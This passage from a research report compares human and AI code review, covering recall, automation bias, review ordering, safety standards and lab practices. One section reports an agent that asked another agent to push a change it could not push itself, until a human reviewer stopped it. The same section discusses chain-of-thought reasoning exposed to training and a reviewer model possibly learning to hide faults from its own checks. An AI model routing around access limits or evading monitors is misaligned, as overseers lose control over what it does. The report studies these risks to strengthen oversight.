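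The same data suggest that people raised about 18% of ChatGPT's useful points, slightly less than the 23% of people's points that ChatGPT raised. This estimate assumes that 39% of ChatGPT's unmatched comments, or about 470, were meaningful. Adding the 100 or so that at least partly matched a human comment gives a total of about 570 useful comments.

This doesn't mean that GPT-4 Turbo reviews code as well as the human reviewers did. A comment only had to deserve a developer's consideration to count as "meaningful", whereas a reviewer had thought each human comment worth writing. Some reviewers may have noticed the same points as the model and decided that they didn't matter. But the calculation shows why a low match rate alone can't prove that the model is the weaker reviewer.

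### What people and agents comment on

Comments on live projects show what reviewers pay attention to, but not how much they miss. Over 95% of the agent comments that Zhong and colleagues collected either proposed an improvement or pointed out a defect. People did both too, but they also asked questions, requested tests and referred authors to relevant code elsewhere. Among the improvements and defects, people and agents raised a broadly similar mix of specific types.

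Some comments include replacement code that the author can accept directly, so it is possible to count the suggestions the project adopted. The approximate numbers adopted below are the totals multiplied by the adoption rates.

| | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| All suggestions | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Share adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Number adopted | about 14,500 | about 14,600 |
| Suggestions about defects | 616 | 33,019 |
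| Share adopted | 53.7% | 16.7% |
| Number adopted | about 330 | about 5,500 |

People's suggestions were over three times as likely to be adopted, but agents made so many more that the two groups contributed almost the same number of adopted changes. Agents contributed about 17 times as many adopted changes that fixed defects. This ratio exaggerates their lead in finding defects, because a person who spots one may describe it in words and leave the code's author to write the fix.

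The 16.6% adoption rate may understate how many agent suggestions identified real problems, because an author may agree that there is a problem but fix it differently or decide that it is too small to fix. Unadopted suggestions still take up authors' time, and there were about five of them for every one that the project adopted.

### The sampling problem

Sashiko was tested on 1,000 bugs that people had missed, so people were bound to score zero, however many other bugs they had caught. Its documentation cites those misses as the reason the agent is in some sense "already above the human level", but a test built this way can't support that comparison. Studies that start from human comments have the opposite bias, because people score 100% on comments they wrote and a model can at best equal them.

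A test set made only of defects that one reviewer missed can make the other look far better, even if the two are equally good. Suppose a person and a model each catch 600 of 1,000 defects, and their misses are independent. Then both catch the same 360 defects, each catches another 240 that the other misses, and both miss the remaining 160. On the 400 defects that the person missed, the model scores 60% and the person scores zero. On the 400 that the model missed, the scores are reversed.

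One-sided sets can still answer a narrower question. Sashiko's 53.6% estimates the share of bugs missed by human reviewers that a model could catch, which a project needs to know when deciding whether to add a model to human review. It does not show what would happen if the project dropped human review, because that depends on how many bugs the model would miss that people now catch. The instruction-file study addresses that question for instruction files, but does not measure what an AI reviewer would add.

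Combining a set of human catches with a set of human misses, as CRBugBench does, is an improvement but does not remove the bias.

Only a minority of changes get reviews from both people and models, though these seem to allow a fairer comparison. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) studied repositories that contained both AI-written and human-written pull requests. People and agents had both reviewed 24% of the AI-written ones and 14% of the human-written ones. These figures overstate how often both examined the code, because about a quarter of the human comments on AI-written changes were commands to an agent, such as asking it to fix a failed test. Projects may also use both kinds of reviewer mainly for difficult or important changes, in which case the results may not hold for other changes.

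### Who tends to catch which defects

The table combines this evidence with the experiments on people and models described earlier. "Moderate" means that a large study of real changes found a wide difference that selection probably doesn't fully explain. "Weak" means that the studies were small or indirect, or that the choice of defects could have produced the result. No row is marked "strong", which would require people and models to review the same real defects, chosen without regard to who had found them.

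| Kind of defect | Who tends to catch more | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or reliability bugs in code | Models | CRBugBench; Sashiko's catches among bugs that people missed | Weak |
| Security flaws | Unclear | Leading agents found about three in four that projects had merged; people's results depend heavily on instructions | Weak |
| Misleading names and poor structure | People | CRBugBench; Crupi and colleagues, with an old model | Weak |
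| Missing checks in code | Unclear | Models struggle to notice omissions, but most developers also missed an absent check for negative numbers | Weak |
| Formatting errors and inconsistencies in instruction files | Models | These made up 31% of AI comments and 7% of human ones in the study by Yang, He and Zhou, but agents recovered few of the human ones | Weak |
| Gaps and false or outdated statements in instruction files | People | Agents recovered few of the human concerns | Moderate |
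| Instructions that are unnecessary or unsuited to the project | People | Agents recovered almost none of the human concerns | Moderate |

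## How a model's review changes what the human finds

Estimates of what a person and a model catch together usually assume that neither sees the other's comments. In practice, the model often comments first, and the person reads its comments before finishing their own review. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 57% of developers who answered questions about AI comments on pull requests had used them to understand the change or guide their attention. People's comments can also steer later reviewers, as in the experiment with missing null checks, but a model can comment on every change. After the person reads those comments, the two may find less together than if they had reviewed separately and combined their findings.

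### How a shared review loses findings

Suppose a model reports a share *m* of the defects. A person reads its review, keeps a share *k* of its correct reports, and finds a share *h* of the defects it missed. The final review then has

recall = *k* × *m* + *h* × (1 − *m*).

If the model reports 80% of the defects, and the person keeps all of those reports and finds 40% of the rest, recall is 88%. The joint-miss formula describes this case, in which the model's review has no effect on the person's own search.

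Reading the review first could lower *h*, because the person may stay near the lines the model flagged or assume the other lines are fine. If *h* falls to 20%, recall drops to 84%. The person may also reject some correct reports. If they also keep only 95% of the correct reports, recall is 80%, and the pair finds no more than the model alone. A better model leaves less for the person to find and gives them more correct reports to reject by mistake. The person may also remove false alarms, a benefit that recall doesn't measure.

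### Developers who started from a GPT-4 review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how a model's review affected 29 developers, 28 of them working professionals. The developers reviewed small programs of 75 to 528 lines, such as a maze generator and a to-do list. Each of the six programs had a Java and a Python version, and the researchers planted 48 issues across the twelve versions. About 70% of the issues concerned maintainability. The rest were functional defects, such as a number converter that used base 8 for hexadecimal instead of base 16.

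The researchers divided the 72 reviews equally among three conditions. In the first, developers worked without a model's review. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT, running GPT-4. In the third, they started from a complete review. The researchers had written a comment on every planted issue, had ChatGPT rephrase the comments, and told developers that the review was automated. Developers could edit or delete the comments they received and add their own.

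| | No model review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review they received (average) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Of these, issues kept (average) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, across all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
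| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept 89% of GPT-4's points on average, but the totals imply 81%, so they apparently discarded a larger share of the longer lists. The points they kept were not necessarily important. Two other developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted issues an average of 2.2, the unaided reviewers' other findings 1.8, and GPT-4's other findings 1.6. Fluent wording may have led developers to keep more of GPT-4's comments. *On Assessing the Relevance of Code Reviews Authored by Generative Models* (2025) found that people ranked generated comments above human ones, and suggested smoother expression as a possible reason.

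Leaving a comment in place also takes a reviewer little effort, whereas the author has to do something about it. For every tool examined in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), at least four in five valid AI comments led to no code change, in line with the low adoption rate in Zhong's sample.

GPT-4's reviews identified an average of 42% of the planted issues. Developers who started from those reviews ended with a median of 50%, the same as developers who had no help. If they kept all of GPT-4's correct points, they found only about 14% of the issues it had missed (8 ÷ 58), though this figure is rough because it combines an average with a median. Pooling GPT-4's review with a separate one by an unaided developer would have caught about 71% if their misses had been independent.

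Tufano and colleagues conclude that the automated review biased the developers' search. But GPT-4 may have reported only the easier issues, which people would have found anyway. One could test this by merging each unaided review with GPT-4's review of the same program. If the merged lists contained more planted issues than the reviews developers wrote with GPT-4's help, the help must have made developers miss some issues they would have found alone. The experiment was also small. Its best estimate is that GPT-4's review had no effect on the odds of finding a planted issue, but given the standard error, the review could have done anything from halving the odds to doubling them.

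The lines that developers commented on are better evidence of bias. A typical reviewer commented on about as many lines with GPT-4's review as without it. Together, though, reviewers who had it commented on 23% fewer different lines, because people who received the same review tended to comment on the same places. On one Java program, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned, while three reviewers with GPT-4's help raised three. Giving everyone the same model review may therefore make human reviewers more likely to miss the same issues, so that each extra person adds less.

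The developers did not save time either. The aided reviews took longer on average, though the differences were not statistically significant and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 timings. Evidence from working projects is mixed. *The Impact of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Code Review Process* (2025) reports that GPT assistance cut the time to merge by more than 60%. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, found that pull requests took longer to close on average with automated review. Both measures include time spent waiting and fixing code, so neither isolates the time reviewers spent reading.

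### What a stronger model would change

GPT-4 is several generations old, and current agents find many more bugs. The complete review gives some idea of the effect of a better model. Developers kept essentially all of that review's points, so recall rose to about 100%. This suggests that developers pass on correct and important comments, and that the GPT-4 condition did poorly partly because GPT-4 missed so much.

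Developers given a review still looked for issues themselves. They added an average of 5.6 issues to the complete review and 4.7 to GPT-4's, compared with the 7.7 that unaided developers reported. Part of the drop is harmless, since developers don't need to repeat points already in the review.

However, even a flawless review saved no time. Developers who received it spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who wrote everything themselves. Those given the review had to understand each comment and check it against the code. A stronger model would save that time only if people checked less, and they would then be less likely to notice its mistakes.

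The complete review also differs from a strong model's review in two ways. It left no planted issues for people to find, so the experiment could not measure how well they search for what a good model has missed. And it contained no planted mistakes, so people who accepted every comment after careful checking looked the same as people who accepted them all without checking. A more useful test today would supply a review that identifies, say, eight of ten planted issues and includes two convincing false alarms.

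### Taking silence for approval

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its failure to report a problem, instead of checking for oneself. One developer surveyed for *Automated Code Review In Practice* worried that reviewers would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 46% of developers said that, at least half the time, they worried their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. The developers offered helpful strategies for most problems with AI review, but none for this one.

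The best-known evidence on how people respond when a tool flags nothing comes from breast screening. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious places on a mammogram (a breast X-ray), but readers are still supposed to examine the whole image. In a 2004 study, Eugenio Alberdi, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues gave 20 readers 60 cases along with the software's output. Half the cases contained cancer, and the researchers chose the cases so that the software had failed on an unusually large share of the cancers. Another 19 readers saw the same cases without the output.

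The readers with computer help detected a smaller share of the cancers. The difference was largest for cancers the software had failed to mark, as one would expect if readers took the absence of a mark as reassurance. The two groups were different people in separate studies, so differences between the readers may explain some of the gap. The software also failed much more often than it would in a clinic, so the results show how a missing mark can mislead readers but not how much harm this does in normal use.

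Reviewers are partly right to trust the files a model leaves uncommented. Suppose one file in ten contains a defect, and a model reports 80% of defects and never raises a false alarm. Only about 2% of the files it leaves uncommented contain a defect (0.02 ÷ 0.92), so a busy reviewer has good reason to spend less time on them. But every defect the reviewer could add is in those files. Defects are also rarer there than in the whole change, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A better model makes this problem worse, because the files it leaves uncommented are even less likely to contain a defect.

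Warning people about AI errors helps somewhat. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people classified tissue samples for an invented disease with advice from an AI system that made systematic errors. A warning about such errors made people less likely to adopt them. But in the last experiment, people who received AI advice still made more errors than an unassisted group. This is evidence that people defer to bad advice, but because people could do the task well alone, it is not evidence that advice from a strong model would hurt them.

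### How labels affect trust

People do not always defer to AI. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 79 master's students and 14 professionals. Each person examined four real vulnerabilities in Java projects and, for each, chose between a patch by GPT-4o and one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without knowing that models had written both. The researchers then falsely told them that a person had written one of the patches and let them change their choices.

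People switched to the other patch in 32 of 186 cases (17%) when the researchers attributed the chosen patch to a model, compared with 12 of 186 (6%) when the researchers attributed it to a person. Students accounted for the whole difference. Professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under either attribution, which is too few cases to show whether they are less biased than students. In more than 70% of their explanations, people did not comment on who had supposedly written the patches.

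All the patches passed the relevant tests, and the researchers had checked that they fixed the vulnerabilities. The experiment therefore measures a preference for human work. It cannot show whether distrust of models helps people detect faults, because that would require some faulty patches.

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment that found the opposite bias in teachers. More than 1,300 teachers saw student work with a deliberately wrong grade. They were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when told that an AI system, rather than another teacher, had given it. For lenient grades, the label made little difference. One of the researchers explains that people take strictness for competence. If that also applies to code, developers might be suspicious of a model's patch but readily accept its criticism of someone else's.

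### When a pair does better than either member

In research on human-AI teams, augmentation means that the pair does better than the person alone, and synergy means that it does better than either the person or the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments in many fields. It measured each effect as *g*, the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results vary.

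On average, human-AI pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Pairs did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

In one experiment cited by Vaccaro and colleagues, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. When identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. One explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

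The pattern has persisted with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect results from 420 papers and found that human-AI pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). The second comparison rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results. Pairs did relatively well when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but this association may have causes other than the division of work.

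These averages may not carry over to code review. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Most tasks involved choosing from fixed options, so a person who rejected a correct answer ended up with a wrong one. In code review, if all of the model's comments go to the code's author, a human reviewer can only add findings, and the pair reports at least as many defects as the model alone. If the reviewer decides which comments the author sees, the work is more like the tasks in the analysis, and a weaker reviewer can make a strong model's review worse.

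CriticGPT, which OpenAI described in 2024, is an early example from code. It was a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise ChatGPT's answers, partly on code into which contractors had inserted bugs. It caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. Contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, but reported fewer nonexistent bugs. The contractors therefore helped mainly by removing false alarms. The model is obsolete and the code came from chatbot answers rather than pull requests, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about current practice.

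More recent evidence from breast screening is encouraging. MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, compared standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, with AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software first estimated each woman's risk. One radiologist then read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the higher-risk ones, with the software's marks available to them. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in this group, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and did 44% fewer readings. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common in the AI group, so the reduction in readings did not seem to cause more missed cancers.

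MASAI does not contradict the study by Alberdi and colleagues, because its software was much newer and determined how many people looked at each image as well as where they looked. The trial compared radiologists with and without AI, so it is strong evidence of augmentation. It cannot show synergy because it had no AI-only group.

### Three orders of work

A team can run the model first and give its review to the person. It can have the person submit a review before seeing the model's. Or it can collect the two reviews separately and have someone else, such as the author or another developer, merge them.

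| Order | Does the person search independently? | Effect on time | Tested on code by counting defects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model first | No | No saving in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues | Yes, in that experiment and for CriticGPT |
| Person first | Yes, until they see the model's review | Adds a stage, but took no longer in a study of X-rays | Apparently not |
| Separately, then merged | Yes | Both reviews can run at once, but merging takes work | Only by calculation from separate reviews |

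An earlier verdict can also bias a model's review, so in the last two orders the team has to keep the person's comments out of the model's input.

Developers seem to like having the model go first. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues had ten people at the Swedish company WirelessCar review two pull requests each. An assistant opened one review with a summary and possible concerns, and only answered questions in the other. Most participants preferred to start with the summary and concerns, especially for large or unfamiliar changes, while some preferred just asking questions about code they knew well. One worried about focusing on the model's suggestions and missing something else. The researchers did not count defects, so they could not tell whether this happened.

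The best evidence on having the person review before seeing the AI's answers comes from veterinary medicine. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (*Who Goes First?*, 2022) asked 19 radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight had to record their own answers first. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%, so seeing the AI's answers early made people more likely to agree with them. On the findings that experts rarely dispute, the second group was more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) but less accurate when it was right (94% compared with 96%).

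Answering first kept the radiologists' judgments independent of the AI, but they then made little use of it, changing only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing its output. Overall accuracy was 90% in this group and 91% in the other, while the AI alone scored 94%. Answering first did not take longer, with a median of 139 seconds per image compared with 152, though 19 people are too few to rule out a modest slowdown.

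Code reviewers might make better use of a late AI review than the radiologists did, because a developer can add a missed defect to the list, while the radiologists had to reverse an answer they had already given. But a developer who has just judged a line correct may still be reluctant to accept that it is faulty. Having a third person merge the reviews avoids this, because that person has no earlier judgement to defend, but merging can lose defects, as it may have done in CRBugBench's pooled reviews.

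The evidence for merging human and model code reviews consists of calculations like the one from CRBugBench. Crupi and colleagues leave experiments on how people and models could cooperate to future work.

Neither order guarantees that the person makes a full effort. Someone who knows that a model will also review the change may read less carefully, even without seeing its comments. If a tool hides the model's findings until the person submits a review, a hurried developer can submit an empty one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that such requirements may teach experienced reviewers to enter meaningless text.

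Tufano and colleagues recommend using an automated review only after the manual one, accepting that this will not save time. Their results give good reason to try this, but they did not test it. A developer at WirelessCar suggested a compromise in which the model first summarises what the code does, the person looks for problems, and the model then adds any others it has found. Developers would keep the help with unfamiliar code that they valued, but would not see a list of findings that might narrow their search until they had finished it. The summary could still mislead them if it described what the code was meant to do instead of what it does.

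## What mixed review needs in safety-critical software

Between 1985 and 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six people massive overdoses, and several of them died. One of its faults was in a single line of code that added one to a one-byte variable each time a routine ran. The program checked the position of the machine's turntable only when that variable was not zero. A byte holds only the numbers 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass the variable returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The line looks harmless, and 100 tests at random points in the count would have had only about a one-in-three chance of exposing the fault.

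Most software teams only need to know that a second reviewer finds some extra bugs. When a bug could kill someone, the team also needs to know how many defects get past both reviewers, and it can justify spending far more to catch each one.

A missed defect can also disable the oversight of an AI system while the software appears to work. Developers often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for signs that it intends to misbehave. If training rewards or penalises that reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that merely looks good. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the training signal in about 8% of episodes. The same error affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time.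 The harm was limited because Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on reading the reasoning. Users would never report a fault like this because it does not cause a crash.

### What safety standards mean by independence

Aviation authorities normally accept DO-178C, a standard from 2011, as a way to show that aircraft software is safe. It lists objectives that a team must meet, and more of them apply when a failure could do more harm. The team must meet some objectives "with independence", which means that someone other than an item's developer verifies it.

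| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |

At levels A and B, someone independent must check that the source code meets its detailed requirements. Under the definition of independence, a tool may also do the equivalent of a human check. But if a tool replaces a required step and nobody verifies its output, the team must first qualify the tool by specifying what it does and giving evidence that it does it.

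Under DO-178C, a model that only adds comments to a complete human review shouldn't need qualification. It would need qualification if changes could skip human review whenever the model reported no problems. The evidence for that would be hard to produce, because the model's findings vary between runs and vendors replace their models every few months. DO-178C predates coding agents, so it does not settle whether a model counts as independent when it reviews code that another copy of the same model wrote.

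IEC 61508 is a general standard for industrial safety systems, such as emergency shutdown controls at chemical plants. Its main rules on independence concern the functional safety assessment, an overall judgement of whether the system is safe enough. The assessor can be an independent person at the lowest of the four safety levels but must be an independent organisation at the highest. Under the 2010 edition, a review agent would count as a support tool, and the team would have to assess how much it relies on that tool.

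No regulator appears to have said that a language model's review can meet either standard's independence requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning mainly covers models that form part of an aviation product or service, not models used to review code. For now, a team seeking certification can use a model to find extra defects, but should not count the model's review as the independent review unless the certifying authority agrees.

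### How AI laboratories divide the work

These standards generally don't cover the code that trains and monitors AI systems, so laboratories decide for themselves how to review it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that a model reviews every pull request at OpenAI, and they warn staff not to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

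OpenAI's code-writing agent and its reviewer are the same underlying model, so Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to get faults past its own checks. Authors change their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on fully model-written pull requests and 53% of its comments on human-written ones. The researchers take the reviewer's similar performance on both as a sign that oversight is still working. This is weak reassurance, because the reviewer would not comment on a fault the model had learned to hide, so the fault would not affect either percentage.

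One OpenAI team has made human review optional. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the team's internal product, which has about a million lines of code, all written by agents. Agents review each other's changes and often merge their own. The team accepts this because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". That is reasonable for a trial product with a few hundred users, but not for software that controls radiation doses, because an overdose can't be corrected afterwards.

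Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes agents that review nearly every pull request at the company but cannot approve any. The share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. More of the findings may be wrong, because an engineer can ignore a bad finding without marking it.

In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, gives a fuller account. Anthropic sorts its code by risk and reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code. Models can approve changes to other code, and people check a sample of those approvals, weighted towards riskier changes. A new AI reviewer starts in "shadow mode", in which a person must approve its comments, and staff try to slip malicious changes past it.

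Clinton also describes an incident that shows the value of human review. An agent that investigated faults could not change the running software itself, but after a model upgrade it asked another agent to push its fix. A human reviewer stopped the change. Clinton concludes that limits should restrict what an agent can reach, including other agents, and should not depend on its instructions.

Anthropic gives each review agent a narrow focus. Agents that run on the same model can still share blind spots, though Clinton says that narrowly focused agents do not. Different instructions can help them find dangers that a narrow request leaves out, but won't supply knowledge the model lacks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The checks then in use had missed all of those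 bugs, so this is a real gain, but automated review would still have missed about two thirds of them.

*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes an 11-hour unattended run at Google in which a model looked for ways to speed up a program. Human reviewers accepted two of its optimisations and rejected four, even though the project had nearly 17,000 tests.

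### Showing that few defects escape both reviewers

A team can measure joint performance by giving both reviewers changes with seeded defects and counting the defects that neither reports. Let *p* be the chance that a defect escapes both. If the results for different defects are independent, the chance that none of *n* defects escapes is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

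(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

If none of 300 defects escapes both reviewers, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is under 1%. This limit is about 3 divided by the number of defects, where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Each escape increases the number of defects the team must test to support the same claim.

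| Defects that escaped both reviewers | Defects needed to claim under 1% | Defects needed to claim under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 470 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

The team has to choose *n* in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good would make the bound too low. The reviewers' true joint miss rate also needs to be well below the target, since a pair that misses 0.5% of defects would have only a 22% chance of catching all 300.

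Published results fall far short of this standard. In CRBugBench, 17.9% of the bugs escaped both human reviewers and the Claude Opus 5 agent. At that rate, the first escape would typically come within about six defects. A careful team should miss fewer, since half of the benchmark's bugs were included because people had missed them, but it would have to cut the miss rate by a factor of about 18 to reach 1%.

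Human time is the main expense. At half an hour each, 3,000 human reviews take 1,500 hours, while the model's reviews would cost about $9,000 at CRBugBench's price. If the two reviewers work separately, people need to review only the changes whose defects the model missed, because a defect it caught can't be a joint miss. If the model misses 20%, that leaves 600 reviews, plus some clean changes so that people don't expect a defect every time. This doesn't work if people normally read the model's comments first, because the test must then reproduce the effect of those comments.

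The result holds only for the versions tested. Yang and colleagues found that some model upgrades caught more bugs overall but missed some that the older model had caught, with regressions of up to 8.9%. A team should therefore rerun at least the model's half of the test after each upgrade.

### Why planted defects are both useful and misleading

The bound applies to real defects only if they are no harder to find than the seeded ones. People can seed only defects they can imagine, and the easiest way is to change one line of working code. Real defects often lie in how two distant pieces of code interact. If real defects escape review three times as often as seeded ones, a 1% bound for seeded defects becomes 3% for real ones. The seeded defects also need to be varied, because a reviewer who recognises a template may catch every defect made from it. The team may learn little more from 300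 defects made from ten templates than from ten defects.

Putting a project's own past bugs back into its code makes the test more realistic, and Yang and colleagues recommend that teams build benchmarks from their own histories. But such a test includes only bugs that somebody eventually found. The CRBugBench agents did worse on bugs that human reviewers had missed, so bugs that nobody has found yet may be even harder for agents to catch.

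Planted targets can also keep reviewers alert. Airport security staff rarely see a real weapon, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Many X-ray machines therefore insert images of guns, knives or bombs into scans of real bags, a practice called threat image projection. After the screener responds, the machine shows that the threat was artificial, so screeners learn about their misses at once. The airport can also estimate how many threats they detect. In laboratory experiments published in 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets with full feedback helped people remain willing to report rare targets afterwards.

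A project could plant defects in live reviews in the same way, though it seems nobody has tested whether this helps reviewers catch real ones. Live reviews would also be a slow way to collect enough planted defects to estimate the joint miss rate. If one change in 50 contains a planted defect, which keeps defects fairly rare, a team needs 15,000 changes to accumulate 300. It would be more practical to estimate the rate in separate test sessions and plant a few defects in live work to keep people alert.

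Planting defects in live code reviews requires an automatic block that stops them from reaching users, and reviewers should know that the practice exists. In 2021 the Linux kernel's maintainers banned contributions from the University of Minnesota, in a dispute that began when researchers submitted deliberately flawed patches without the maintainers' consent.

### Dividing and limiting the work

People who read a model's review first tend to look where the model looked, so it is safer for the person and the model to review the code separately first. This holds only if whoever merges their two lists keeps the findings that only one reviewer made.

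Giving the person and the model different tasks could also reduce the number of defects they both miss. In guidance for organisations that use its tools, Anthropic recommends having models run the same review passes on every change. People then judge whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable, and a code owner has to approve it. Osmani (2026) proposes a similar division, in which authors supply tests and other evidence that a change works, and reviewers focus on risk and intent.

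However, a special assignment can narrow a reviewer's attention. A person judging only intent could easily miss the fault in the Therac-25's counter, and a model checking only security might fail to report a wrong dose. It would be safer to give each reviewer a special assignment, but also to list the system's worst outcomes and ask for any fault that could cause them. Naming a danger can help a good deal, as the security instruction did in Braz and colleagues' experiment.

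Because human effort is limited, reviewers should focus on the code where a defect would do the most harm. Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, worked with developers to design a tool that shows a risk rating for each file and line. In a survey of 43 practitioners who had watched an animated demonstration, 63% expected the tool to reduce their effort. The survey measured only expectations, so it does not show whether the ratings would help people find more defects. The ratings could also mislead reviewers. If a model analyzes a faulty line incorrectly, it may both fail to report the fault and rate the line as safe, which would steer the human reviewer away from a defect the model had missed.

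Ratings based on what the code controls avoid this problem. A team can decide in advance that every change to a radiation interlock or an AI monitor needs a full human review. The size of a change is a poor basis for a rating. Anthropic describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine but would have broken login. Its review agents caught the problem, and the engineer said they would have missed it.

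Random audits check whether the sorting works. Redwood Research suggests that reading 100 random samples of the training signal's input would probably have exposed the error that affected 8% of episodes, if the auditor knew what to look for. The chance that none of the 100 samples would include the error is 0.92<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 4,000. An earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so 100 samples would have had at most a 1% chance of including an affected episode. A 95% chance would take at least 30,000 samples, by the 3 ÷ *n* rule.

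Audits are even less useful for stopping individual defects. Suppose models approve 10,000 changes, 20 of which contain a dangerous defect, and people audit 300 at random. The sample has about a 45% chance of including at least one of the 20, and the auditor might still miss the defect. Audits can show that a process is failing badly, but most dangerous changes won't be in the sample.

Even a well-designed process fails if there is too much to review. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data on 22,000 developers from the vendor Faros AI, which show that merges without review rose by 31.3% as teams used more AI. Capping the volume of changes at what reviewers can handle prevents this. If five reviewers each have six hours a week and a proper review takes 45 minutes, they can review 40 critical changes a week. If agents produce 60, the other 20 have to wait.

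Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* argues that line-by-line human review cannot keep up once agents write most of the code. That is a good reason to automate more of the review for ordinary software, but it may be a reason to write less code when a defect could kill someone.

### What it costs

Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for deciding whether a reviewer should report a possible bug:

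value = P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose checking a finding takes $20 of a developer's time, and a false alarm costs another $10. If catching a bug saves $100, the finding is worth reporting only when it has at least a 27% chance of being right. If catching the bug saves $100,000, a 0.03% chance is enough.

OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. That is sensible for most code, but for safety-critical code the formula favours reporting many more of the doubtful findings. Trębacz and colleagues let each project adjust this balance in its instructions.

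The formula treats each finding separately, though, and people probably check their hundredth false alarm of the week less carefully than their first. The Claude Opus 5 agent reported about six findings per change. If each finding takes ten minutes to check, the findings on 40 changes a week take 40 hours, more than the 30 hours the five reviewers spend on their own reviews. If about two in five findings are wrong, as experts judged for the AI review tools that Zhang and colleagues studied, 16 of those 40 hours go to false alarms.

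Model fees are small by comparison. Anthropic's multi-agent reviews average $15 to $25, so 40 of them cost at most about $1,000. Spending more on models doesn't always help much. In CRBugBench, a prompt that encouraged wider exploration improved performance by up to 5.8% for 10% more money, while teams of agents improved it by 4.7% at over five times the cost. A safety-critical team should therefore budget mainly for people's time.

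### Whether people should stop inspecting code

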